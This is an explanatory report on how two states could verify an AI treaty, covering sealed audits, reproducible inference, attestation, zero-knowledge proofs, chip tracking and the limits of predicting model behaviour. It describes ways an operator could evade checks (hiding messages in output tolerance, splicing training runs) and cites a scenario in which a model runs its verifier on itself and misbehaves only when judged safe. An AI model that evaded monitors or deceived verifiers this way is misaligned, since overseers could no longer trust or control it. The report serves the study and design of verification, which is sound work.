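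Cankaya would leave such judgements to AI inspectors working inside the sealed room. The inspectors would have to resist being misled by text that A had planted in the records. The states could also re-examine old records with better inspectors, so a cheat would have to guess what future software might detect. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the records would add roughly 0.01% to the cost of running a large model.

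Some failed checks would be false alarms. If a harmless fault spoiled one check in a million, 10,000 checks a day would produce a false alarm about every 100 days. A could then blame a violation on a fault, and B might mistake a fault for cheating. Cankaya wants the two states to agree in advance how they would investigate a failed check and how much more A would have to reveal at each stage.

### Getting the same answer twice

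The audit works only if the auditor can reproduce A's recorded answer. Randomness and rounding can both prevent this, and rounding is harder to deal with. Models usually choose each token partly at random, but the auditor can easily repeat those choices if A records the seed, the number that started its random number generator.

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits, but the order in which they add numbers can still change the result. That order depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processes together.

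*Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured the effect in models that turn text into lists of numbers. Repeated runs under the same conditions gave identical results. Changing the batch size altered the numbers by up to about 0.0000001 in 32-bit arithmetic and about 0.0001 in 16-bit arithmetic. In one 8-bit set-up, results changed by up to 0.03 depending on what else was in the batch. In a language model, if two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding error can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ substantially.

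B could accept approximate matches, but this would give A room to cheat. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, warns that an operator could use this tolerance to hide messages in its outputs, change its software or add undeclared work to a batch. Researchers have proposed several remedies since 2025.

One way to check which model an operator ran is to measure how much its results differ from the auditor's. In *DiFR* (2025), the auditor reruns the model with the declared weights, precision, settings and seed, then tests whether ordinary rounding could explain the difference. A different model, or a less precise version of the same one, should produce a bigger difference. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares compact fingerprints of the model's internal activity, which, unlike hashes, are similar when the activity is similar.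 In the paper's experiments, the method caught every unauthorised change to the model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms, and it worked across different types of chip. Catching a hostile state would be harder, because it would design its changes to escape detection.

Cankaya argues that auditors can check for an exact match instead of an approximate one, because rounding errors are predictable as long as the order of the additions doesn't depend on which part of the chip finishes first. If A records the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, the batch size and how it divided the model between chips, an auditor can reproduce the answer down to the last bit. Cankaya did this for several types of NVIDIA chip with software that imitates their arithmetic, so the auditor doesn't need the same hardware. The rounding errors also show which set-up A actually used.

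His demonstration used a model with only four billion weights, and he hasn't yet made the software efficient. An expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip in software takes about 10,000 times as much computing as using the real chip. At that rate, 10,000 checks would take as much computing as 100 million ordinary answers, or a tenth of a day's work for a data centre that produces a billion answers a day. Auditors could avoid most of this extra computing by rerunning the work on the same type of chip, using Cankaya's method of withholding the recorded answer.

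Auditors need even more information to check some models. Many large models contain groups of weights called experts and send each token to only a few of them. If the best expert for a token is already at capacity with other users' requests, the model may use a different one. Baker and colleagues point out that the auditor then has to rerun the whole batch, so other users' requests must also be brought into the sealed room.

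### Why training is harder to check

A training run is harder to repeat than a single answer, which a model can produce in seconds and which depends on little beyond the weights, the question and the batch. A large run can occupy thousands of chips for months, and each step builds on all the steps before it. Exact repetition is possible in principle, since Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic equipment, but nobody could afford to repeat every run in full. Baker and colleagues propose that the operator save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from different points in training, and that auditors repeat randomly chosen stretches between consecutive checkpoints.

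Repeating even one stretch of training takes a lot of computation. If the earlier training run of $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations is divided into 1,000 equal stretches, each takes $9 \times 10^{21}$ operations. Running the finished model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so a 1,000-token answer from a model with 100 billion weights takes about $2 \times 10^{14}$ operations. Repeating one stretch of training therefore takes about as much computation as repeating 45 million such answers.

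Capturing the evidence is also harder during training, because the chips constantly send one another updates to the weights. Cankaya's hashing computers would have to either surround the entire cluster or handle the traffic on its internal links, which carry far more data than its connection to the outside world.

Random sampling also works badly against some forms of cheating. A could join the first half of an innocent training run to the second half of a forbidden one. Every stretch would pass except the one containing the join, and if B repeated ten of the 1,000 stretches, it would have a 1% chance of including that one. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that need little computation on every stretch, as well as repeating a few stretches in full. A could also write "training" code that copies in finished weights hidden in the data, so that they appear to be the result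 of training.

The auditors could make these tricks harder by requiring A to start from random weights and use the data in an order it didn't choose. They could also test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it should have just processed, as real models tend to do. But a random order can't be fixed in advance when a model generates its own data during training, as is common in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Baker and colleagues report that researchers have done only limited experiments on these defences, and that someone might find an attack that defeats them all.

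### Letting the chip vouch for itself

The states could skip the sealed room if A's own chips produced accurate reports of their work. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that keeps a calculation private and produces a signed statement, called an attestation, of which code it ran.

This would suit A and B's testing duty well. A would supply its encrypted weights, B would supply its encrypted test questions, and both would approve the test program in advance. The chip would run the program and sign the result without showing A the questions or B the weights. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has used this technology in a pilot to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a data privacy non-profit. NVIDIA, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of the technology.

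An attestation proves only that certain code ran. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns against treating it as proof that the code protected the right information. If both states approved a program with a flaw that exposed some of the weights, the chip would still produce an accurate attestation that the program ran.

The bigger problem is whether two rivals could trust the chip. Baker and colleagues list several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets defeated the security features of leading companies' chips. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of this and related technology. Manufacturers can't repair some hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million NVIDIA H100 chips at \$30,000 each would cost \$120 billion. A could also tamper with the chips, because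 they would be in A's buildings. Whichever country the chips came from, the other would suspect a hidden back door.

### Proof without trusting A's chips

Cryptography offers a way to check A's work without trusting A's hardware at all. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the private information that makes it true. In this case, A would publish a cryptographic commitment to its weights. For a public question $x$ and answer $y$, A would then prove that it has weights $w$ which match the commitment and satisfy

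$$C(x, w) = y,$$

where $C$ is the model's calculation. B would learn that the committed model produced this answer to this question, and could check the proof on its own computer. If the committed model was also the one that passed the agreed test, B would know that the tested model produced the answer.

The proofs are slow to produce. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on an NVIDIA A100 chip to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. The same chip could do the ordinary calculation in under a second. But A needs to prove only a random sample of its answers, so the $3/n$ rule makes the amount of computation more manageable. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to rule out violations above 0.028% in a fleet of 200,000 chips.

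He estimates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many chips for the same number of proofs, which is still only 0.5% of the fleet. The estimate extrapolates a trend from models of up to 13 billion weights. The proofs use whole-number arithmetic, while AI chips normally use floating-point arithmetic and round as they go, so A's proof covers only a close approximation of its actual calculation. Nobody has yet put Cankaya's bit-exact method inside a zero-knowledge proof, and doing so would take even more computing power.

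Cryptographic proofs of inference may be getting faster. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* reports that a company called Attestable claims to prove 53 tokens per second on one H100 chip, and that an ordinary processor can check the proofs in less than a second. The company calls these early results, and it still converts the largest part of the calculation to 8-bit whole numbers.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) replaces the full proof with a method that avoids most of the computation. The operator commits to a record of its whole calculation, and the verifier checks randomly chosen parts of it, which requires looking up some of the model's weights. A customer checking whether a company is serving the right model might accept this, but A would want more protection before letting B see any of its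 weights.

### What the smallest disclosures give away

Even a one-word verdict reveals some information, and a treaty would involve many verdicts. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an AI auditor that reads private files inside a trusted execution environment and answers questions about them with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A limit on the number of questions provably caps what a hostile verifier could extract at about 80 bits per session. A 200-gigabyte model contains $1.6 \times 10^{12}$ bits, so stealing it this way would take about 20 billion sessions.

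That protects the weights, but many valuable secrets are much smaller. Seven bits could reveal the fewest units out of 100 that A's negotiating agent would accept, so A would need to control which questions B could ask as well as how many.

Failures can also leak information. In Cankaya's sealed room, B's computer could deliberately give a wrong result when it found something interesting in A's data. The computers would then disagree and produce no verdict, which would give B one bit of information. Cankaya proposes that the states agree on a maximum number of such faults and investigate if it is exceeded. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that when AI systems question each other under supervision, an entirely accurate exchange can still reveal a secret bit by bit, including through the moments when one side breaks it off.

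Zero-knowledge proofs also reveal some information about the model. Standard versions reveal its architecture, because the proof has to follow the steps of the calculation. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving the answers of commercial AI services, lists what it would still expose, including the timing of responses, the length of the model's hidden reasoning, upper limits on the model's size and the moment when the operator switches to a new model. Customers can already see some of this, but a rival government might learn a good deal from the rest, especially the dates of new models.

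*Privacy Foundations* points out that testing a system with attacks can show that it leaks more than its designers promised, but can't show that it is safe, because a better attack may exist.

### Six layers

Baker and colleagues think states should combine six methods so that each can catch what the others miss. The first uses security features built into AI chips, such as trusted execution environments. The second uses network taps like Cankaya's, and the third sensors that measure things like electricity use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and each state's own intelligence agencies.

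| Method | What it proves | What it reveals | Readiness | Trust in hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Re-execution in a sealed room | A sampled answer came from the declared model and passed the auditor's checks | A verdict, plus small leaks through faults | Engineers are testing some parts; the full system is a draft | Each state trusts its own computers, and both inspect the optical parts |
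| Trusted execution environment | A certain program ran on a certain chip | Whatever the program outputs | On sale now, but researchers keep finding flaws | Both states must trust the chip and its manufacturer |
| Zero-knowledge proof | An answer came from the committed weights | Usually the architecture, plus details such as timing | Works on mid-sized models at high cost | B needs to trust only the computer that checks the proof |
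| Six layers together | Declared work is accurate and allowed, and there is no large undeclared work | Varies by layer; interviews and spying are the hardest to limit | The layers that rely on people could start first; the others need years of research or major investment | Varies; the layers that rely on people need little or none |

If A had a 50% chance of getting past each of the six layers, and the layers were independent, it would have a 1 in 64 chance of getting past them all. In practice, the layers are not fully independent. The taps and the sensors, for example, both depend on trustworthy computers to analyse what they collect, so one hidden flaw in those computers could weaken both.

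The sensor layer also depends on re-execution. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains that a power meter can't confirm that A did the work it declared, so A could declare a job it never ran and use the electricity for a secret one. A also controls the chips' speed, the precision of their arithmetic and what they do when idle, which affect how much computing A gets from each unit of electricity. B would have to rerun samples of the declared work, and Baker and colleagues add that B would need to look for near-duplicates, because A might do one job and declare it twice.

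Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around all three technical layers until researchers make much more progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but their value depends on how many people A would need for a violation and how loyal those people are. One official might be enough to change the instructions of A's agents, whereas a secret training run might involve hundreds of engineers and technicians.

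Engineers have begun to test the technical layers. Amodo is combining network taps with the *DiFR* test on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing is running a similar test site with H100 chips, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including the failures. The field is still tiny. About 40 people attended the first workshop on verifying AI treaties, according to Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*.

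## Whether the disclosed model is the one in use, and the only one

Suppose State A gives State B the complete weights of a model, and B confirms that the model passes their agreed test. B still doesn't know whether A's data centres are running that model (identity) or whether A is also running a different model somewhere else (completeness). Exchange and narrow checks differ most on these two questions, because B can't answer either by studying the disclosed model.

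### What a matching file shows

If the hash of B's file matches the one A published, B has the file A committed to. The match doesn't show which file A's computers have loaded, because the file is the same whether or not anyone runs it. Asking A's system for the hash of its own weights wouldn't help, because the system could only repeat a number A had given it. B needs evidence from the computer itself, such as a signed report from a chip B trusts or a record of the chip's work that B can re-run. B also needs new evidence continually, because A can swap models at any time.

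The disclosed model can behave very differently depending on its prompt and tools. A might run it on one rack with instructions to answer questions about phone bills and access to a billing database, and on the next with instructions to find weaknesses in a power company's network, a list of addresses and a command line. Both racks would pass a hash check, so B would have to see the prompts and tools to tell them apart. Publishing the agents' instructions, as *Treaty-Following AI* suggests, would not show B whether A was using those instructions, or only those.

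Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, changes the weights and therefore the hash. But developers often store the change separately. One common method leaves the original weights alone and adds a correction built from two narrow tables of numbers. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million weights. If the tables are 16 numbers wide, the correction has only

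$$2 \times 10{,}000 \times 16 = 320{,}000$$

numbers, about 0.3% as many. The original file keeps its hash, though the combined model might no longer refuse anything. A's declaration would therefore have to cover everything the computer loads, including corrections, prompts and tools.

Scher and Thiergart would authenticate a model by checking that the code and weights in a protected part of the chip are the same during evaluation and deployment. An honest state could find this condition hard to meet, because developers may edit a system prompt several times a week and A could hardly run a service if every edit required a new test. But if edits never required one, A could test a harmless set-up and deploy a dangerous one. A and B would therefore have to agree which changes require another test. They might, for instance, retest after any change to the weights or tools but only record changes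 to the prompt.

### Testing a service from outside

If A offers its model to the public, B can compare the service's answers with those from its own copy of the disclosed weights. Since the answers are partly random, B has to compare how often the two systems give each answer.

When B asks its copy to name an animal, the copy might answer "otter" 30% of the time. B then asks A's service the same question 1,000 times. If the service runs the same model with the same settings, B should get about 300 otters, and the count should fall between roughly 272 and 328 in 95% of such tests. If B gets 380, the model or its settings are different. Smaller differences take more questions to detect. B would need about 8,400 questions to reduce the typical random error to half a percentage point.

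A mismatch doesn't show that A cheated, because A might have added a system prompt that B doesn't know about or compressed the weights to save money. A match is also limited evidence. If A changed the model in a way that affected one answer in a million, B would need about 3 million random questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected answer. B also can't question a system that A uses only inside its own government. The comparison deters cheating only if A can't distinguish B's questions from everyone else's, as Duclaux and colleagues found for black-box tests in general.

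The fingerprinting methods in *TOPLOC* and *DiFR* are more sensitive because the auditor also gets information about how the model calculated its answer. But they need A to record that information, so B can't use them on a service whose operator won't cooperate. Outside tests are best suited to catching a company that quietly serves its customers a cheaper model. They are unlikely to catch a government running a secret model, since it has no reason to offer that model to the public.

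### Lessons from autonomous weapons

Arms control researchers have faced a similar problem with weapons software. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) considered a treaty that would ban weapons that choose and attack targets on their own but allow remotely controlled ones. Both kinds can use the same aircraft, sensors and computers. A remotely controlled drone might already find and track targets automatically and need only a person's order to fire. Turning it into a banned weapon "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch", and even a drone without such a switch might need only new software.

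Gubrud and Altmann therefore thought it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software had no autonomous option. They also expected states to reject the attempt as far too intrusive. Their alternative was to check, after an attack, whether a person had ordered it:

1. An operator selects a target and orders the attack. The console records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander.
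2. A device attached to the console hashes this record and stores the hash with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its hardware and software designs are public.
3. The console sends the hash to another glass box on the weapon, which also records when the weapon fired.
4. The state keeps the full record. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the hashes, which reveal nothing about the fighting.
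5. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks for the record. It checks that the record matches the hash and that the order came before the shot.

The hash would expose any later change to the record, but it would also match a record that the state had staged beforehand. Gubrud and Altmann accept that proving who gave an order is difficult, and they describe the design as a sketch. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann 2024) still recommends secure records.

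A and B could use similar records for their AI agents. Cankaya's sealed audit already works much the same way, with hashes provided first and the full records later. If B traced an attack to one of A's registered agents, the records could show what instructions the agent had received and what it had done. B wouldn't need to understand the agent's weights, and A could change its software as often as it liked, as long as the recording continued.

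However, records would help less with cyber attacks than with drone strikes. After a drone strike, the state that launched it only has to show that a person gave the order. If B accuses A of a cyber attack, A has to show that none of its agents was responsible. Even complete records from every registered agent would not rule out an attack by an unregistered one.

### Why disclosure can't show that there is nothing else

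If A shows B ten models, B learns that A has at least ten. Disclosing more models would raise that minimum but could not show that A has no others. The same is true of research papers and training logs. B therefore has to look for things that an undeclared model would need and that A would find difficult to hide, such as chips, electricity and people.

An undeclared model might run on chips that B already knows about. Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips do and shows that too little time is left over for a violation. For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours to account for each day. Suppose A can account for all but 5,000. An NVIDIA H100 does about $10^{15}$ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed, the missing hours allow

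$$5{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 4 \times 10^{14} = 7.2 \times 10^{21}$$

operations a day. At that rate, a run of $10^{25}$ operations would take almost four years. But if A had a hundred such data centres and could combine their missing hours, it would take two weeks. An accounting gap of about 2% is harmless in one building and serious across a country.

B also needs to know that the declared work is real, so compute accounting relies on re-running samples of it. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals alone, such as the share of computing used for training, cannot rule out covert development.

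Scher and Thiergart also favour physically limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but a very slow link to the outside. Answering a question takes only a few kilobytes of text, whereas chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to its weights. At 10 megabytes per second, one full update for a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, would take more than five hours. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing A's code. The limit will become less effective if researchers find ways to train models with less communication, a possibility that Scher and Thiergart consider one of the main difficulties for verification.

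### Counting the chips

None of this helps with chips that B doesn't know exist. Scher and Thiergart would look for these by tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, whereas secret data centres may be hard to detect, and a state could link several small ones to train a single model.

Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips already in use and install cameras to check that none are removed. New chips could report their own locations. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers a server within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of it. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret key, but a state that extracted the key could use it to answer from somewhere else.

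The United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips, according to an estimate that Astral Codex Ten credits to the AI Futures Project's research on covert projects. Most of the chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as entire power plants produce. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as NVIDIA and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

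The Plan A scenario describes the search in more detail, though with slightly different numbers. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) explains that the search begins with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Within a year, the governments have accounted for the chips of every company with more than 0.001% of the world's AI computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by an H100's, and warns that this ignores memory and software.

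About 1% of sales remain untraced, mostly because smugglers didn't record their customers or owners had retired the chips. Investigators use satellite images to find half of these, and the two governments offer money and amnesty to anyone who comes forward about the rest.

A comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post from the project, quotes the project's estimate of how much computing power China could hide. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This 80% confidence range assumes that both countries carry out their plans competently. The 1.5% in Astral Codex Ten's summary is therefore close to the pessimistic end of that range. According to the post, members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects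 and are still very uncertain.

Nobody has tried to find every AI chip in a country whose government wants to hide some, but estimates of smuggling suggest it would be difficult. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of China's total, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000. China could declare these chips under a treaty, but if it didn't, it would be hard to tell from American sales records how many it had left out.

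Epoch AI also maps data centres. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch's researchers combine satellite images with building permits and other local legal documents. This works well in the United States, where many of those documents are public, but a government hiding a data centre would not publish a permit for it.

### What the missing 1.5% could do

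It matters a great deal what the 1.5% is a percentage of. Astral Codex Ten says at one point that the United States could be confident of auditing at least 98.5% of China's chips, but the range in the follow-up post is a share of the world's computing power.

If 660,000 H100-equivalents are a third of China's total, China had about 2 million at the end of 2025. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts worldwide sales from 2022 to 2025 at about 20 million, using Epoch AI's estimates for NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon chips. That figure excludes Chinese-made chips, and both totals have grown since. In the Plan A scenario, 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001% of the world's total, so the total is about 280 million.

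The last column below shows how quickly the missing chips could complete a run of $10^{25}$ operations, if they all worked together at 40% of an H100's 16-bit speed.

| Stock of chips | Total, in H100-equivalents | 1.5% of the total | Time for $10^{25}$ operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China, end of 2025 | 2 million | 30,000 | 10 days |
| Worldwide sales, 2022–2025 | 20 million | 300,000 | 1 day |
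| World total in the Plan A scenario | 280 million | 4.2 million | Under 2 hours |

If A and B set their threshold at $10^{25}$ operations, a state with 30,000 hidden chips could break the rule about three times a month. Those chips would need roughly 40 megawatts of electricity, including cooling, which is not unusual for a data centre. A state with 300,000 chips would need about 420 megawatts and would find them much harder to hide in one place.

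A hidden project would still struggle to keep up with the best models. A training run of $10^{27}$ operations would occupy 30,000 chips for more than two and a half years. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says training GPT-4 required about 25,000 chips, but that experts think a single leading model could require millions by 2030.

This is why Plan A can tolerate some missing chips. Astral Codex Ten reports the project's calculation that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage if it used 1.5% of its computing power to build the most dangerous military AI it could. Finding 98.5% of the chips could be enough to prevent such an advantage, but not to verify that A has declared every training run above $10^{25}$ operations.

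The decade also depends on algorithms improving slowly. In the discussion under *AI 2040*, one commenter pointed out that if both governments learned of an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, each could use it without the other knowing. The hidden 1.5% would then be far more dangerous, even with the same number of chips.

Ordinary computers are less of a worry. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* notes that the largest successful training run on scattered machines reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and that run still used specialised AI chips. It cites Plan A's estimate that training one leading model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and personal computers, which no government could arrange secretly.

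Rented chips are a more realistic problem. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents are available for rent, and reports that Chinese companies already rent American ones. A could train an undeclared model on chips that B had located correctly, perhaps even chips on B's own territory. B needs to know who is using each chip as well as where it is.

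Counting chips is much less useful for detecting a model that already exists. A 200-gigabyte model fits in the memory of four H100s, with room left for its calculations. No national count would be accurate enough to detect four chips out of 20 million. They could not train a leading model or serve the public, but they could run an agent.

### Keeping the weights in a few places

Since B can't find every small group of chips, it could try to keep the weights from reaching them. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside a data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. If every copy is in a few known buildings, B can use sealed audits there to check all the model's work. Plan A includes a similar measure and would also have guards search people for storage devices as they enter and leave.

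Developers already have good reasons to stop thieves from taking their weights. Keeping weights confined under a treaty is harder, because the government that might take a copy also controls the building. B's inspectors would have to watch the exits from the start of training. If they arrived a year later, they could stop new copies from leaving but couldn't show that A hadn't already made one. Confinement is also impossible for a model that anyone can download.

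Exchanging weights would undermine confinement. If A sends its weights to B to prove which model it is using, a copy then exists in a country where A's guards have no authority. B could run it on four chips in any office, and A would have the same difficulty proving that B wasn't doing so. If that model later attacked someone, the weights alone would not show which state had run it. A sealed audit avoids this problem because the weights stay in A's building.

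### People who know

If an undeclared model exists, some people will know about it. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and note that both can check many kinds of claims, including claims about models, development practices and chip production. An engineer could tell B that a second model exists even if B did not know where to look for it.

If a secret training run involves 300 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is

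$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%.$$

With ten people, the chance that at least one reveals the project is only about 10%. A would choose people it trusted and could threaten their families, so the real chance might be much lower. But a large project gives A less choice about whom to include.

Intelligence agencies are also more likely to detect large projects. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argued that national intelligence should be able to reveal any banned weapons activity big enough to be a significant strategic threat. In their 2013 paper, they reasoned that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive development and testing, which would be hard to hide. This argument applies fairly well to training a leading model, which takes many chips, a lot of electricity and a large staff. It is much weaker for a small team running a finished model, who could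 test it indoors on a few computers.

### What B could establish about each duty

B's ability to check whether A has declared its training runs depends less on the disclosed model than on how many chips B can't account for. If B is confident that A has no more than 30,000 hidden chips, it can calculate that they could perform at most about $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ operations in a year at the earlier speed. B could then be fairly sure that A had not secretly trained a model with more operations than that within the year, but not that A had obeyed a limit of $10^{25}$. The states could raise the limit to a level they can check, which would leave smaller runs unregulated, or put more effort into finding hidden chips.

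For the testing duty, B could establish that the disclosed model is the one in use in A's declared data centres. A would make cryptographic commitments to everything its computers load, keep hashed records of their work and let auditors re-run a random sample. B could also be fairly confident that A had no large undeclared service. By the earlier figures, a billion answers a day from a model with 100 billion weights would take at least 5,800 H100s. The Plan A scenario accounts for each company's chips above a lower threshold of 2,800 H100-equivalents. But B could not rule out that one of A's ministries was using an untested model on a few dozen chips.

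The duty not to attack is the hardest to verify, because an attack may need few resources. Sealed records could show what A's registered agents had done, and B could reasonably treat missing or altered records as a violation. If the attacker was not a registered agent, B would have to work out who was responsible from traces on its own networks, intercepted messages and informants, as it would after any other cyber attack. A's disclosed weights would help only if B recovered a copy of the attacking model to compare them with. Even then, a match would not prove A's guilt if B or a thief also had the weights.

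## Whether reading a model's weights lets another party predict its behaviour

Suppose state A has given state B the complete weights of its model, and sealed records confirm that A's agents run this model with known prompts and tools, and nothing else. B can now run an identical copy, but supporters and critics of disclosure disagree about whether B could predict what A's agents will do.

B could predict what one of A's agents would do by running its own copy on the same text, but only if B knew exactly what the agent was about to read. What an agent reads next depends on what it finds on a network, what other agents send it and what A's officials tell it to do. To predict that A's agents won't attack, B therefore has to establish how they would respond to a vast number of inputs that nobody has written yet. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation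 of Artificial Superintelligence* is based partly on the view that nobody can predict a model's behaviour with any certainty in situations unlike those in its training.

### What mathematics rules out

People who think prediction is impossible often cite Rice's theorem, from 1953. It shows that if some programs have a certain behaviour, such as attacking a power station at some point, and others don't, no single procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that behaviour. The theorem doesn't cover facts about a program's text, such as its length.

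Suppose B had a procedure that could always tell whether a program would attack. B could take any program P and write a new one that runs P in isolation and attacks when P finishes. The new program attacks only if P finishes instead of running for ever, so applying B's procedure to it would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so B's procedure cannot exist.

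Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) give a more direct version of this argument in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. A developer who has a copy of the verifier's software can build it into a model. The model runs the software on its own code, then misbehaves if the verdict is "safe" and behaves well if it is "unsafe", so the verdict is wrong either way.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that no procedure can settle any significant question about the alignment of an AI that can carry out every possible computation. It also uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that such an AI might be safe even if its safety can't be proved within a given formal system.

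That conclusion is too strong for A and B's purposes, because B only needs a procedure that works on A's model, not one that works on every possible program. Rice's theorem is compatible with knowing that a particular program is harmless, such as one that prints "no" whatever anyone types. Melo and colleagues point out that developers could build an unlimited number of provably safe systems by starting with parts they have proved safe and combining them only in ways that preserve safety. The theorem doesn't rule out building leading language models this way, but developers don't do so.

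Rice's theorem also assumes that programs can run forever. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) proves a version of the theorem for an idealised kind of neural network that carries information from one step to the next. But an ordinary network does a fixed amount of arithmetic on an input of limited size and then stops. Melo and colleagues note that if the input is $L$ bits long, a verifier could in principle try all $2^L$ possible inputs and check each output.

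Nobody could do this in practice. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of different inputs that are 1,000 tokens long is

$$(10^5)^{1000} = 10^{5000}.$$

A billion chips, each checking a billion inputs per second since the beginning of the universe, would have checked fewer than $10^{36}$ inputs by now. A thousand tokens is only a page or two of text, much less than an agent reads in an ordinary task.

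Agents are harder to predict because they run the model in a loop. Melo and colleagues explain that a loop with no guaranteed end can make Rice's theorem apply again, even if every run of the model inside it stops. An operator can prevent this by limiting the number of steps, but each extra step multiplies the number of possible histories that B would have to check.

Melo and colleagues prefer to avoid prediction by having the operator put a filter after the model. The filter would check every output and replace any unacceptable one with something harmless. If it classifies outputs correctly, the system as a whole is safe whatever the model does. But whoever writes the filter has to solve the same problem that made A and B's duty hard to define, which is how to tell whether a command is part of an attack on a power station.

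### Proving something about many inputs at once

B can't check inputs one at a time, but it might be able to check them in bulk. Suppose one unit in A's model computes $0.8a - 1.3b + 0.2$, and B knows that $a$ will be between 0.4 and 0.5 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.2. The lowest possible result is

$$0.8(0.4) - 1.3(0.2) + 0.2 = 0.26,$$

and the highest is 0.47. These two calculations cover every possible combination of $a$ and $b$ in those ranges. A verification tool can pass the ranges on to the next layer of units, and the next, until it has a range for the final output. If that range contains nothing forbidden, the tool has a proof.

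The ranges tend to become too wide to be useful. In a real network, $a$ and $b$ may depend on the same earlier units in a way that prevents $a$ from being at its lowest when $b$ is at its highest, but this simple method includes that combination anyway. Better tools track some of these dependencies. If the range is still too wide, they divide the inputs into smaller groups and repeat the calculation for each, but the number of groups can grow enormously.

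*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which each tool receives a network, a range of inputs and a claim about the outputs. The tool must either prove the claim or find an input that violates it within a time limit. The test networks include a set of 45 small ones that generate turning advice for aircraft to avoid collisions.

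The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million weights, and the claims about it concern changes to some or all of the pixels. A model with 100 billion weights is over 700 times larger. The gap is much wider for language, where the competition's sentence classifiers have about 4,000 weights. Their input is 30 numbers that a much larger language model has calculated from the sentence, and the proofs don't cover that model. Ladner and colleagues call neural network verification an open problem.

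A proof may also apply to a slightly different network from the one A runs, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic while chips round their results. The organisers had to change their rules this year to handle cases where rounding decides whether a claim is true.

Even a tool that could handle 100 billion weights would need a precise claim to prove. The claim that no instruction in any language will lead an agent to damage B's electricity grid is hard to write in numbers, unlike the claim that a model will still classify a picture as a stop sign if no pixel changes by more than a certain amount.

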